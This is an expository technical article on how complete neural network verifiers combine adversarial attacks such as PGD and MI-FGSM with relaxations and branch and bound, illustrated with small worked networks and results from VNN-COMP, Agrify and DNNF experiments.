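# Combining adversarial attacks with complete verification of neural networks

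## The question a verifier must answer, and its two kinds of evidence

A neural network verifier is a program that decides, by proof rather than testing, whether a trained network satisfies a stated condition on every input in a given set. The condition might be that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most some small amount, or that a collision-avoidance system never gives certain advice in certain situations. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020. The report on its latest edition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), lists thirteen tools and 3,618 problem instances.

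Most strong verifiers combine adversarial attacks with proof search. An attack searches for a single input that breaks the condition. It is usually quick, but it proves nothing when it fails. Proof search has to account for the whole input set and can take minutes or much longer. The reasons for combining them follow from the question a verifier must answer.

### Networks, properties and margins

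A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by A, adds b, applies the activation function and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each entry separately. A ReLU is active if its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The activation pattern lists which ReLUs are active at a given input. On the inputs that share a pattern, the whole network is one linear function plus a constant, so the network is piecewise linear, possibly with a very large number of pieces.

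Even tiny networks can be hard to interpret. Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the exact maximum of its inputs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). A second network has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9). It seems to approximate the maximum, but its behavior on other inputs is not obvious from the weights.

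A property is a claim that a network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set. Verifiers usually turn the condition into one number, the margin, which is positive exactly when the condition holds. If the output y must stay above −5, the margin is y + 5. For a classifier, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the output can be expressed as a single margin, since "and" becomes a minimum, "or" becomes a maximum, and a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute both. The verifier must then decide whether the extended network's single output is positive on the entire input set.

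The two definite answers are sat and unsat, and newcomers tend to reverse their meanings. A competition specification describes a counterexample, which is an allowed input at which the network violates the property, and the verifier must determine whether one exists. Sat (satisfiable) means that one exists, so the property is false, and unsat means that none exists, so the property is proven.

### Why sat is easier to show than unsat

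One property to check for Bollig's second network is that its output exceeds the larger input for all inputs between 0 and 100. The margin, which is the output minus the larger input, is 0.049 at (3, 2) and 0.026 at (4, 9), so the property holds at both points. At (4, 93) the network returns 92.79 and the margin is −0.21. This one counterexample makes the answer sat, and anyone can check it by running the network on (4, 93). If the third test and the next million had also given positive margins, the property would still be undecided, because infinitely many inputs would remain.

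The competition's rules reflect the same asymmetry. When tools return different answers, the one that returned sat must provide a counterexample, which the organisers then evaluate on the network. A tool gets 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

A counterexample can still be hard to find. Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Katz and colleagues had stated the result in 2017 alongside their verifier Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof.

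One gap was that the original proof gave no reason why a violating input, the natural certificate, should have a reasonably short description, given that inputs are real numbers. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit per ReLU. A given pattern reduces every ReLU to linear constraints, so solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) determines in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern violates the property. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) does use an input as the certificate, a rational one whose length has a polynomial bound. The difficulty of the problem comes from the number of ReLUs, not from the continuum of inputs, and the problem is polynomial when that number is bounded, because a program can try all 2ᵏ patterns of k ReLUs.

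The other half of the proof encodes a logic formula as a network. The formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Two ReLUs per input compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. One more ReLU per clause computes max(0, 1 − t), where t is the sum of the values of the clause's three literals. At a true-or-false assignment, this term is 1 if the clause is unsatisfied and 0 if it is satisfied. The output is the sum of the |xᵢ − ½| terms minus the sum of the clause terms, so it never exceeds n/2 and equals n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies every clause. Proving that the output stays below n/2 is therefore the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

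That network has a single hidden layer, so verification can be hard even for shallow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification is also NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, with convex sets of allowed inputs and target outputs, if the depth may grow.

On the unsat side, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies monotonicity and several other properties that quantify over all inputs as co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the counterpart of NP in which the "no" answers have short certificates. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that two-layer networks are enough for co-NP-hardness. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which few theorists expect, some true properties have no short proof of any kind. These are worst-case results, and many practical instances are easy, but no verifier can be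 expected to avoid exponential effort on every instance.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proven when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always answers sat or unsat correctly. (Real tools compute in floating point, which is a source of trouble in its own right.)

Two entrants to VNN-COMP 2026 illustrate incompleteness and unsoundness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs an attack, then tries to prove the property with fast bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. Its method is sound but incomplete. SobolBox samples the network, optimises from the most promising samples and compares the range of outputs found with the property. It can answer unsat on that basis, but its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because a range built from samples may miss the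 worst output. Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" more broadly, for any method that can only refute properties. In the narrower sense used here, an attack that either answers sat or gives no answer is not unsound.

### Bounds from above and from below

The property holds exactly when m, the smallest margin over all allowed inputs, is positive. A verifier can usually determine whether m is positive with much less work than computing its exact value would take.

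Because m is the smallest margin over all allowed inputs, the margin at any one of them is an upper bound on m. An attack tries allowed inputs and keeps the lowest bound it finds, U. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and projects it back onto the allowed set after each step.

No number of evaluations gives a lower bound. For that, a verifier needs a relaxation, a simpler over-approximation of the network. The relaxation allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so the smallest margin it allows, L, is at most m. Together:

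L ≤ m ≤ U

If U is zero or negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample and the answer is sat. If L is positive, the margin is positive everywhere and the answer is unsat. As long as L ≤ 0 < U, the question is open. Suppose the true minimum is 0.3, an attack has already found it, so U = 0.3, and the relaxation gives L = −0.2. The attack cannot lower U any further, so the verifier can only reach an answer by raising L above zero.

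The gap between the two bounds is hard to close. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation available within the broad family of methods that relax each neuron separately. On image classifiers, both normally and robustly trained, it did little to narrow the gap between PGD's upper bound and the lower bounds of existing, faster methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter constraints for single neurons and verifies more properties with them. But it also points out that the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier to compute than the original problem, so a complete verifier eventually has to do something other than tighten its relaxation.

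### The triangle relaxation

The relaxation from which most others descend appears in Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose a ReLU receives an input z that lies between l and u over the region in question. If u ≤ 0 the output is zero throughout, and if l ≥ 0 it equals z throughout, so neither case needs any approximation. The trouble is the unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u. Ehlers replaces its output d by anything that satisfies three linear constraints:

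d ≥ 0, d ≥ z, d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of d against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges, and the points above them are values the relaxation allows but the ReLU cannot produce. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so it shrinks as either bound approaches zero and vanishes when the neuron becomes stable. When every unstable ReLU is relaxed this way, minimising the margin is a linear program.

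In an example from Bunel and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−2, 2]. One ReLU receives their sum s and outputs a, the other receives −s and outputs b, and the network returns y = −a − b. The property is y > −5, so the margin is 5 − a − b. Both ReLU inputs range over [−4, 4], so both neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network one neuron at a time, allows a and b to reach 4 together and gives a lower bound of −3 on the margin, which is inconclusive. This bound is far too low, because a = 4 needs s = 4 while b = 4 needs s = −4. The triangles keep the dependence on s through the bounds a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4, so the margin is at least 1 and the property is proven. The input (2, 2) has a margin of exactly 1, so L and U are equal.

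At s = 0 the relaxation allows a = b = 2, although both outputs are really zero. This error doesn't affect the smallest margin in this example, because that margin happens to lie at the ends of the range, where the triangle has no error. In deeper networks, the ranges l and u of later neurons come from approximations of earlier ones, so the errors build up.

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow, so current tools mostly propagate linear bounds directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026. This version keeps the triangle's upper edge and replaces the two lower edges with one line through the origin, whose slope α can be between 0 and 1. Working backwards through the layers then gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, and this takes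 about as much computation as one gradient.

### Branch and bound

When L stays at or below zero and the attack has found nothing, the verifier splits the problem. Branch and bound keeps a list of subdomains, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes one from the list, splits it and computes bounds on each part. It discards any part whose lower bound is positive, because that part cannot contain a counterexample, and returns the others to the list. The verifier reports unsat if the list becomes empty, and sat as soon as it finds an allowed input with a margin of zero or less.

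Verifiers commonly split in one of two ways. They can halve the range of one input, which works well when the network has few inputs, or they can treat the active and inactive cases of an unstable ReLU separately, which Bunel and colleagues found far more effective on convolutional networks with many inputs. Both tighten the bounds. A smaller input range brings l and u closer together throughout the network, and a ReLU with a fixed state needs no triangle.

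In the example above, a single split at s = 0 makes even the crude interval bound sufficient. Where s ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first outputs at most 4, so the margin is at least 1. Where s ≤ 0, the two ReLUs swap roles and the bound is the same. Since the margin is positive in both parts, the verifier discards them and finishes.

ReLU splitting also explains why the method can be complete. Once every unstable ReLU in a subdomain has a fixed state, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact minimum. With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ such subdomains, which is consistent with the NP-completeness result. The running time therefore depends on discarding most of them early and on how quickly each one is processed. Bound propagation originally could not fully account for ReLU splits, so verifiers used linear programming for that. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021),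 in *Beta-CROWN*, built the splits into the propagation itself and report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs. A graphics processor can now handle tens of thousands of subdomains at once.

### Two small networks

The running examples are two networks, each with a single input x in [−1, 1]. Each network's output must stay positive over this range, so the output is the margin.

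f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4x − 2.2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

h(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5)

The network f violates its property. It rises slowly from 0.2 at the left end to a peak of 0.8 at x = 0.5, then falls steeply, crosses zero at x = 17/18 (about 0.944) and ends at −0.1. Its counterexamples fill the last eighteenth of a unit, under 3% of the interval. (The bare term 0.4x needs only an identity neuron.)

The network h is safe. It equals 0.6 up to x = −0.5, falls linearly to 0.1 at x = 0, and stays there up to x = 1. Its minimum margin is therefore 0.1, which it attains on half of the interval.

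| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 17/18 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| h(x) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### The usual order of work

Verifiers generally start with the methods that need the least computation. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, PGD starts from a large batch of inputs, and the run ends if it finds a violating input. Otherwise, a single pass of bound propagation follows, without any splitting. A positive lower bound proves the property and ends the run. If the bound isn't positive, the bounds on the inner neurons become the starting point for branch and bound, which continues, with further attacks on the subdomains, until it finds an answer or time runs out. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, works in a similar order. It tests a fixed number of simulated inputs, then moves from coarse over-approximations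 to finer ones and finally, where possible, to an exact analysis. The order affects efficiency but not soundness or completeness. Agate, a newcomer at VNN-COMP 2026, ran its attack and its branch and bound in parallel.

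## Running attacks before the proof starts

Whether an opening attack finds a counterexample depends on where the search starts, what it minimises, how it chooses each step and how often it restarts. A verifier with a weak attack can still answer correctly, but it has to use branch and bound to find counterexamples that a better attack would have found.

### One run of PGD

PGD looks for a low margin inside a box, where each input has its own lower limit l and upper limit u. One run works like this:

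1. Choose a starting point x, either the centre of the box or a random point in it.
2. Run the network on x. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and return x.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, by backpropagation.
4. Move every input by a fixed step α, against the sign of its own gradient entry.
5. Clip every input to its allowed range and go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

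In symbols, with m for the margin at a point, steps 4 and 5 are

x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇m(x)), l, u)

Using only the sign of the gradient works well on a box. If the margin were linear, its minimum would lie at a corner, and signed steps move every coordinate a full step toward that corner. A raw gradient step would barely move the inputs to which the network is less sensitive. Clipping each coordinate of x gives the nearest point in the box, which is the "projection" in the method's name.

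Attacks outside verification often maximise the training loss, usually cross-entropy. In the pipeline of Li and colleagues, PGD instead minimises the violation objective, for instance the margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks with the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes, so it can round to zero when the network is very confident. The gradient of a margin computed from raw scores avoids this problem because it is not scaled by that probability.

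An attack on the network f from the running example starts at x = 0 and uses a constant step of 0.25, an eighth of the interval. The slope at 0 is 0.4, so the attack moves left to reduce the margin. It visits −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, where f = 0.2. The next step would take it to −1.25, but clipping returns it to −1, and the same happens on every later step. The counterexamples are at the other end of the interval, past the peak at 0.5, and more steps from this start will never reach them.

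Above 0.5 the slope is −1.8, so the run moves right instead. Starting from 0.6, it moves to 0.85, where f is still 0.17, and then to 1, where f = −0.1. This point is a counterexample, so the run stops after two steps.

### Restarts and blind samples

The usual remedy for a bad starting point is to restart the attack from another one. A uniform random point in [−1, 1] lies above 0.5 with probability 1/4, so ten independent restarts on f all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. With 64 restarts, the probability falls to about one in a hundred million. The MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN uses 64 restarts by default, according to MathWorks' reference page *networkVerificationOptions*.

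A random sample, with no gradient steps, hits the violated part of f with probability 1/36. Ten samples find a counterexample about 25% of the time, against 94% for ten PGD runs. This comparison slightly favors PGD, because each run computes several gradients, while a sample needs only one pass through the network. About a hundred samples do as well as ten PGD runs, so the two methods differ little in one dimension.

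This changes with more inputs. Suppose the network has five, and its margin is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(x₅), so a point is a counterexample only if all five values are zero or less. A random sample succeeds about once in 60 million tries. A PGD run succeeds if it starts above 0.5 in all five coordinates, which has probability 1/1024. Sixty-four restarts would find a counterexample only 6% of the time. With 10,000 restarts, PGD would almost certainly find one, while 10,000 random samples would almost certainly not.

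Some verifiers still use blind sampling. NNV starts by simulating the network on sampled inputs, which requires only forward passes. The search therefore works on any network the tool can run, and it catches properties that fail on a large share of the input set. The same group's newer Python tool, n2v, includes PGD-based falsification, according to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

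NNV also has a probabilistic mode that bases its verdict on samples. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested it in *NNV3* on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector. They combined random falsification with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a calibration sample to predict a set of likely outputs. With 9,230 calibration samples per property, the tool returned unsat on all three in 111 to 132 seconds each. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% probability of giving an output inside the predicted set. The network f, which violates its property on nearly 3% of its inputs, should fail such a test. A network that violates its property on one input in two thousand could pass, so Tumlin and colleagues do not present the verdict as a sound proof.

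### Attacking one wrong class at a time

A restart changes an attack's starting point but not its objective, and for classifiers the objective can steer the attack in an unhelpful direction. The gradient of the margin depends on whichever incorrect class currently scores highest, and that class may never be able to overtake the correct one.

Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], and the correct class leads class A by 0.3 + 0.2x and class B by 0.5 − 0.7x. At x = 0 the leads are 0.3 and 0.5, so PGD on the ordinary margin reduces the lead over A. It moves left and ends at x = −1 with a margin of 0.1. An attack on B alone, from the same start, moves right and reaches x = 1, where B leads the correct class by 0.2.

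Attacking each wrong class separately removes this failure. It also matches the competition's robustness properties, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a disjunction, where a counterexample is an input for which the network predicts any one of the other classes. But it multiplies the computation by the number of wrong classes. Ten classes require nine attacks, which take 57,600 gradient computations at 64 restarts of 100 steps each, and a hundred classes require 99 attacks. Attacking after a first round of bounds can save some of this work, because the attack can skip every wrong class that the bounds have already excluded.

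### Diversified starts, momentum and ensembles

In a small box around an image, random inputs often give nearly identical outputs. PGD then makes much the same run from each one, so sixty-four random starts help much less than sixty-four distinct runs would. Output-diversified starts spread out the starting points' outputs instead. For each start, the attack draws random weights for the output scores, takes a few signed steps that increase the weighted sum, and begins ordinary PGD from the resulting point.

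The network f has a single output, so a random weight amounts to a choice between raising it and lowering it. Lowering it from x = 0 repeats the failed run. Raising it moves x through 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.75, one step past the peak, and ordinary PGD then descends to the counterexample at 1. Success still depends partly on luck, because a run that stopped diversifying at exactly 0.5 would move back to the left. MathWorks documents this kind of attack as an option for α,β-CROWN. Another option adds the GAMA loss, a term that at first rewards outputs far from those at the original input and then fades so that the margin dominates.

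Momentum deals with small obstacles along the way. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

g ← μg + ∇m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₁, then x ← clip(x − α · sign(g), l, u)

Dividing by the 1-norm, the sum of absolute entries, stops one steep gradient from dominating. With a single input, each new term is +1 or −1. If μ = 1 and the last three gradients had the same sign, a gradient with the opposite sign only reduces the sum from 3 to 2, so the search keeps going through the dip. The sum can also carry the search across a flat stretch, such as the one in the safe network h to the left of −0.5, where its value is 0.6 and its slope is zero. Plain PGD started there never moves. Momentum doesn't help the search on f from x = 0, because every gradient on the way points left.

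Some failures affect every attack that relies on gradients, so ensembles combine attacks with different weaknesses. AutoAttack, which is often used to measure the robustness of image classifiers, combines gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack can find adversarial examples the others miss, but when an input resists them all, the ensemble has to run every attack in full.

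An attack that needs less computation may also succeed more often. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the comparison covers only attacks, not proof search. Still, a saving of that size matters in verification, where the attack and the proof share one time limit.

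*Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares attacks inside a verifier. Its own set-based attack falsified 60.3% more instances than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one signed gradient step instead of repeating it as PGD does. The count covers only the first 50 iterations of each run, so that the speed of the attacks doesn't affect it. This is decent evidence that the choice of attack matters even when proof search follows. The comparison doesn't measure what a verifier would lose without an attack, and branch and bound may find many of the same counterexamples later.

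### The order of the stages

The safe network h needs all three stages of the α,β-CROWN pipeline: the attack, the single bounding pass, and branch and bound.

The attack finds no counterexample. Starting points below −0.5 don't move, and the value there is 0.6. The others reach or start on the flat part, where the value is 0.1.

In the bounding pass, which covers the whole interval, the two ReLUs of h receive inputs in [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5], so both are unstable. Replacing the second by its upper line and the first by a line of slope α gives

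h(x) ≥ −0.15 + (α − 0.75)x

The best choice is α = 0.75, which gives a lower bound of −0.15. That isn't enough for a proof.

Branch and bound then splits the interval at 0. On the right half, both ReLUs are active and h equals 0.1. On the left half, the first ReLU is inactive, and the bound for the second gives h ≥ 0.1 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.1 there. Both halves have positive lower bounds, so the answer is unsat.

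Li and colleagues say that users can combine falsifiers and verifiers in other orders. Bound propagation takes little compute, and if it runs first on an easy safe instance, a single pass would make the attack unnecessary. It can also help on an unsafe instance. For f, the single pass gives the lower bound 0.05 − 0.15x, whose minimum over the interval is at x = 1, which is a counterexample. An attack that started from that point would succeed at once, whereas the attack from x = 0 failed. But if an attack runs first and succeeds, no bounding is needed, and this happens often on benchmarks with many false properties.

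MathWorks documents five values for the position of the attack: "before" (the default), "after", "middle", "input_bab" and "skip". The documentation doesn't define them further, though "input_bab" presumably runs the attack during branch and bound on the inputs.

### How much to spend

The default budget in the same documentation is 100 steps for each of the 64 restarts, and the attack stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. The first step is an eighth of the width of each input's range, and a decay factor of 0.99 shrinks the steps. If the factor applies at every step, the hundred steps together could still cross the range almost eight times. A run that fails under these settings is therefore almost always stuck rather than short of distance, so a new start or a new objective will help more than extra steps.

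α,β-CROWN's configuration for the 2023 competition uses quite different values for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces this configuration, which sets 10,000 restarts and the order "after". These networks have only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, so a graphics processor can run thousands of starts in parallel, and the five-input version of f shows how the extra starts can help. The configuration also switches off the separate bounding pass, so little may run before the attack even though the order is "after".

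That configuration also has an "attack patience" setting, which starts another PGD search after 80 seconds of input splitting. The 186 ACAS Xu instances in VNN-COMP 2026 shared a budget of six hours, an average of 116 seconds each, so 80 seconds is about two thirds of the average. If an instance is still open by then, it is reasonable to suspect that the first search missed a counterexample.

Budgets for the same tool differ between benchmarks. *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, by the Hugging Face user zhouxingshi, sets 100 restarts on a set of power-grid networks for GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that extends branch and bound to nonlinearities other than ReLU. These numbers seem to follow no general rule and look like the result of tuning.

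A demonstration in the MATLAB documentation gives some idea of what the early stages can do alone. It takes 20 images of handwritten digits, lets each pixel change by up to 0.01, and runs both PGD with 100 restarts and a bounding pass, without branch and bound. This finds violations for 13 images, verifies 4 and leaves 3 unproven, so only those 3 would have needed a complete verifier. The demonstration covers one plain network and 20 images, so it is not a benchmark.

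The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) runs MI-FGSM repeatedly on each property, with different settings each time. Varying the settings protects against a step size or momentum that suits one image but not the next, which restarting with identical settings does not. Branch and bound then runs for up to 1,800 seconds per property, and the verifier stops early if a timeout looks likely.

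Their averages on CIFAR-10 are for pixel changes of up to 2/255. The networks classified 78.19% of the images correctly and withstood the MI-FGSM attacks on 66.39%, so the attacks found counterexamples for nearly 12% of the images. The verifier proved robustness for 61.97%, which left about 4.4% undecided. Those images may have counterexamples that the attacks missed, or they may have none. The networks were trained with a method meant to make proofs easy, so the undecided share could be larger for ordinary networks.

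### What a finished attack can hand to the prover

A failed attack leaves behind its best point and a positive upper bound U. For a yes-or-no question U is of little direct use, because it does nothing to raise the lower bound. (The points themselves can help to choose the next split, which is a separate technique.)

When the question needs more than a yes or no answer, a successful attack can narrow the search that follows. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents Agrify, a tool for finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Agrify first runs PGD to get a coarse adversarial example at some distance ε̂ from the original image, measured as the largest change to any pixel. The smallest such change can't exceed ε̂, so the exact search can ignore everything further away.

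The exact search is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y becomes four inequalities and one binary variable a:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force y = z when a = 1, the active case, and y = 0 when a = 0. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly Ehlers' triangle, so the relaxation differs from the real network only in dropping the requirement that a be 0 or 1. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, and a smaller radius keeps more neurons stable, so the solver has fewer combinations to try.

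For example, if the original input to f is x = 0.8, one PGD step of 0.25, clipped to the box, reaches the counterexample x = 1, so ε̂ = 0.2. The verifier then needs to search only [0.6, 1], where the ReLU's input x − 0.5 is always positive. The ReLU, which is unstable over the full interval, no longer needs a binary variable, and f reduces to the line 1.7 − 1.8x. This line crosses zero at 17/18, so the smallest violating change is 13/90, or about 0.144.

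Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same point with three hidden neurons and the input (−2, 0, 3). The attack finds an adversarial example at (−1, 0, 2.5), so ε̂ = 1. Within that radius, one neuron is always inactive, one is always active and one is unstable, so the program needs only one binary variable. With a radius of 2, all three neurons would be unstable, giving eight combinations to consider instead of two.

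The experiments used a radius of 15/255 and the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives total times in seconds. MIPVerify solves the same kind of program without the attack, and Venus is a branch-and-bound verifier that only decides whether a counterexample exists.

| ReLUs in the network | Adversarial / robust images (Agrify) | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
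| 48 | 96 / 3 | 203 | 1,452 | 50 |
| 60 | 87 / 12 | 566 | 2,262 | 67 |
| 1,024 | 83 / 15 | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 |
| 500 (robustly trained) | 4 / 94 | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 |

Agrify is faster than MIPVerify on all four networks, but Venus is faster than both on the first three. Venus solves an easier problem there, since it doesn't look for the smallest change. The abstract claims a speed-up of up to 69 times, but the largest ratio between these totals is about 35.

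That ratio comes from the robustly trained network, and the attack probably contributed little to it. Ninety-four of the network's 98 images have no adversarial example within 15/255. Any real adversarial example that PGD found for them lies further away, so the neuron ranges computed from ε̂ are no tighter than those the property's own radius would give. A likelier cause is that Agrify computes those ranges with symbolic intervals, which track how neurons depend on the inputs. The alternatives are either very loose or, when they call the solver for each neuron, very slow. The experiments change the radius and the bounding method together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

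By the same reasoning, the attack shrinks the program only when the goal is to find the nearest adversarial example, which ordinary verification doesn't require. If ε̂ is within the allowed radius, the coarse example is already a counterexample, so the answer is sat and there is no program to solve. If ε̂ is larger, the property's own radius gives tighter ranges than ε̂ does.

Agrify's default setup also doesn't strictly prove robustness. Its program looks only for inputs that the network assigns to the runner-up class on the original image, so when it has no solution, the network might still assign some input to another wrong class. Agrify's counts agree with MIPVerify's on every network in the table, which suggests that this rarely matters on these images. A version meant to give proofs would have to solve a program for every wrong class.

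De Palma and colleagues use attack results even earlier, during training. Their training objective includes a term that shrinks the triangles of unstable ReLUs so that a verifier can later compute tighter bounds. They drop this term for any training image where the attack finds a counterexample, because tight bounds help prove true properties, and a property the attack has just broken is unlikely to become true.

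## Attacking properties other than misclassification

An off-the-shelf adversarial attack needs a classifier, an image, a radius and a correct label, but many properties involve none of these. DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a grayscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. One safety property requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the probability of collision is at most 0.1. Neither output is a class label. The property also covers every possible image, so there is no original image to perturb.

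### Turning the property into a classifier

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, change the network instead of the attack. Their tool, DNNF, adds layers before and after the network to make a two-class classifier, in which class 1 means that the input violates the property. The steps are:

1. Negate the property and write the result as an "or" of "ands". With P for the probability of collision and S for the steering angle, DroNet's property becomes (P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5). Each bracket is one way to violate the property and becomes a separate subproblem.
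2. Write the conditions of each subproblem as a system Av ≤ b, where v lists the network's outputs and inputs. A strict condition such as S < −5 becomes S ≤ b′, where b′ is the largest floating-point number below −5.
3. Add a layer at the front that computes xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)zᵢ. The attack can then always search the same box, with every zᵢ between 0 and 1.
4. Copy the inputs to the end of the network, next to the outputs, so that a condition can involve both.
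5. Add one ReLU per condition, which computes ReLU(aⱼ·v − bⱼ). This is zero if the condition holds, and otherwise it is the amount by which the condition fails. The score of class 0 is the sum of these ReLUs, and the score of class 1 is always 0.

The sum is zero exactly when the input meets all the conditions and is therefore a counterexample. Because the sum is never negative, class 1's score can equal class 0's but never exceed it, so DNNF counts a tie as a violation. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when no subproblem has a violating input. The proof relies on every bound having a largest number below it, which is true in floating-point arithmetic but not for the real numbers.

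The method covers any property that combines linear inequalities on inputs and outputs with "and" and "or". It can also compare two networks by joining them into one network with two parallel paths. The method fully supports 16 of the 17 existing benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues examined. The exception is a cruise-control benchmark with a property about behavior over time. The implementation accepts only boxes as input sets and fully supports 13 of the 17 benchmarks.

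The same idea is useful for proofs. *DNNV* (2021) describes a companion tool that translates properties into whatever form a given verifier accepts. Some competition benchmarks also move part of the property into the network. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, LinearizeNN's output limits depend on the input, so its designers add a connection that carries the input to the output. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf computes its constraint violations inside the network because the specification format had no trigonometric functions. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) still uses DNNF to run FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and a similar iterative attack on networks trained to imitate a physical system.

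### The 2021 experiments

Shriver and colleagues ran six falsifiers through DNNF: five adversarial attacks (L-BFGS, FGSM, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and PGD) and TensorFuzz, a fuzzer, which generates inputs at random. They compared these with four verifiers (Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and ERAN) and gave each run up to an hour on eight processor cores. The table combines the violations found by the tools in each group.

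| Benchmark | Problems | Found by verifiers | Found by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (self-driving car) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST, properties over all inputs | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet, properties over all inputs | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Among 37 ACAS Xu problems not known to be safe, the falsifiers also found three violations that the verifiers missed. Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

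The verifiers scored zero on DroNet because none of them supported its residual blocks, so that result doesn't measure how well they search. The DAVE result is more informative because the benchmark applies the same 50 properties to two networks, one with 10,277 neurons and one with 82,669. Neurify falsified 33 properties on the small network but ran out of memory on the large one before finding any violation. The falsifiers' median time was 20.2 seconds on the small network and 20.7 seconds on the large one.

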